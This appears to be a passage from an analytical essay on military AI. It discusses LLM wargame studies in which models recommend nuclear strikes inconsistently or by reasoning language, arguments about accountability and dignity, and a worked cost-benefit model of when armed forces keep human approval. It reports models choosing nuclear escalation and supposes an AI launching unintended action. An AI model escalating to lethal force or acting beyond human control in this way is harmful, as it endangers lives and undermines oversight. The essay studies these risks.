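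The five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones when its side was already winning comfortably. In a further test, every prompt told the model which language to reason in. With the rest of the prompt in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it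 reasoned in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in nearly every condition.

These games provide data about language models, as Panda and Reddie stress, and can't show what human leaders would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise doesn't claim that models mirror real decision-makers or states. The games also don't show that a machine would start more wars than a president. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people who play with nothing at stake may be reckless too. A military would also give a model its own instructions, documents and human staff, any of which could change its advice.

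The games are more useful as a warning about the limits of testing. A deadline, an objective or a different language can change a model's choice, and a real crisis will combine such details in ways no tester has tried. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Engineers can measure a drone's recognition errors over thousands of trials, but they can't measure how often an AI adviser would start a war in the same way, because that would require thousands of real crises.

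### Who answers for a death

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the weapons made very few mistakes. Imagine that a drone's software misidentifies a family's van as an ammunition truck, and the drone kills the people inside. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might not be fair to blame anyone, because the programmer and the commander could not have predicted the error and punishing a machine makes no sense.

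The usual reply is that an armed force can assign responsibility in advance, as navies do when they hold a captain responsible for everything that happens aboard. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine similarly holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use. Such rules establish whom to investigate, but they don't make it fair to blame a commander who had no way of knowing how the weapon would behave.

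Better AI would reduce the number of such deaths. It could also make each one harder to explain, because a system that combines thousands of clues has no single faulty step for investigators to find.

A human approver can make accountability worse, because an operator who has half a second per target will get the blame for mistakes that nobody could have caught in that time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Responsibility therefore requires someone with the time, information and authority to refuse. A commander who spends an hour deciding whether to send drones down a road may meet that standard better than an operator who quickly approves sixty targets.

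The argument from dignity concerns the victims. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that a decision to kill should involve a human who can understand what it means to take a life. On this view, a machine that decides which people are targets wrongs them even if it decides correctly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant".

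Critics reply that war already kills people without anybody thinking about them as individuals. An artillery crew firing at a map reference never sees who is there. Following the dignity argument would also mean more civilian deaths if machines are more careful than people. If strikes with human approval killed 20 civilians and the same strikes without it would have killed ten, requiring approval would have led to ten more deaths. A defender of dignity could accept this, as many people accept that police may not torture suspects even when it might save somebody, but it would be hard to justify to the families of those ten people.

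Dignity is no objection to a gun that shoots down missiles. The problem is most serious when a drone hunts for people.

These two arguments don't weaken as machines become more accurate, but they give an armed force no military reason to keep its rule. They matter to a defence ministry mainly when voters, allies, courts or its own officers insist on them.

### Leaders want to be obeyed

Political leaders have selfish reasons to keep the largest decisions for themselves. A president who let an AI system decide when to open an offensive would still take the blame for losing the war. He would also give up the chance to settle for less than victory, and none of the models in Payne's games ever settled for less. Even if an AI adviser were brilliant, a leader would still want to be able to ignore it. These reasons could grow stronger with advanced general AI, because the company or officials who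 controlled the system's instructions could gain great influence over the state.

The same wish for obedience can also be a reason to remove human judgment lower in the chain of command. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best formations, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army cleared the city anyway. But a government that needs thousands of people to carry out an order always risks many of them refusing.

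Autonomous weapons lower the risk of refusal by reducing the number of people involved. If an operation needs 50 officers and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If machines do most of the work and only three officers remain, the chance falls to 6%. The lack of emotion that keeps Arkin's robot from killing in anger would also keep it from hesitating out of pity.

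A machine may also fail to obey. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. A ruler who wanted complete obedience would try to train models out of stopping like this.

Self-interest therefore gives leaders little reason to protect the judgment of a lieutenant or a drone operator. In a democracy, it may even conflict with the law, which expects soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, and a force with few soldiers has few people who can refuse them.

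### When human approval is worth the delay

The reasons can be combined in a simple test. An armed force will tend to keep human approval of a decision while

cost of delay < errors prevented + value of control + political cost of change.

The loss from delay is what the force expects to lose by waiting for a person. Errors prevented means the harm from machine mistakes that the person catches, minus the harm the person does by overruling good decisions. The value of control is the benefit of stopping unintended behaviour through human approval, plus whatever leaders gain by deciding for themselves. Political damage includes trouble with allies, legislators, voters and the force's own officers, so responsibility and dignity have most of their influence here. The test is a way to predict what a force will do, and it doesn't settle what would be right.

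This example uses invented numbers for a base under drone attack, where one point is the damage from one drone hitting the base. Waiting for an operator to approve fire lets eight more drones through in each attack, which adds 8 points of damage. Without approval, present software has a 5% chance per attack of shooting down a friendly aircraft, which would do 300 points of damage. Operators would prevent two-thirds of these mistakes, so approval avoids an expected 10 points of damage per attack (5% × 300 × 2/3). The extra control it gives is worth only 1 point, because the crew can switch the gun off anyway, and avoiding the political damage of a rule change is worth another 1. The benefits of approval total 12 points, more than the 8 points of damage from delay, so the base keeps approval.

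The stakes are thousands of times larger in the decision to start a military campaign. Success is worth 100,000 points, and waiting a day for the country's leaders to decide lowers the chance of success from 70% to 69%, so the delay loses 1,000 points. There is a 5% chance that the AI planner recommends a disastrous campaign, which would lose 200,000 points. Leaders would catch half of these mistakes, so their review is worth 5,000. There is also a 1% chance that the system would launch something nobody had intended, which would lose 500,000, so human control is worth another 5,000. The political damage from letting a machine start a war is 2,000.

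Then a much better AI arrives and cuts the chance of a mistake from 5% to 0.3% in both cases. Nothing else changes.

| | Drone defence, present AI | Drone defence, better AI | Campaign, present AI | Campaign, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors prevented | 10 | 0.6 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Value of control | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Political cost of change | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
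| Total reasons to keep approval | 12 | 2.6 | 12,000 | 7,300 |
| Result | Keep | Drop | Keep | Keep |

With the better AI, the military stops requiring human approval at the base but still requires it for the campaign. Reliability alone would justify dropping it in both cases, because the errors that approval prevents now matter less than the delay it causes. The military keeps approval for the campaign for reasons of control and politics, which matter more there because an unintended war is much worse than an unintended shot.

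The result for the campaign could change if the enemy's staff also became much faster. A day's wait might then lower the chance of success from 70% to 62%, a loss of 8,000 points, which is more than the 7,300 points in favor of waiting. The leaders could respond by deciding in an hour instead of a day, an option that the crew of a base under attack doesn't have. They would also lose less by waiting if they had a technical lead over the enemy.

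Real officials can't look up these numbers, and some are harder to observe than others. A commander can count the drones that got through while operators were deciding, but nobody can count the wars that human control prevented. A ministry that trusts only what it can measure will therefore undervalue human control. War also tends to make delay more harmful and the rules politically easier to change.

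The two decisions can also become one. During a tense border crisis, an automatic gun might shoot down a foreign aircraft and start a war that neither government wanted. If that mistake lost 200,000 points instead of 300, the operators would be worth 400 points per attack, even with the better software's 0.3% error rate. If only one such mistake in ten led to war, they would still be worth 40 points, five times what the delay loses. A force could therefore have good reason to require human approval before a gun fires during a crisis, but to let the same gun, with the same software, fire by itself once a war is under way.
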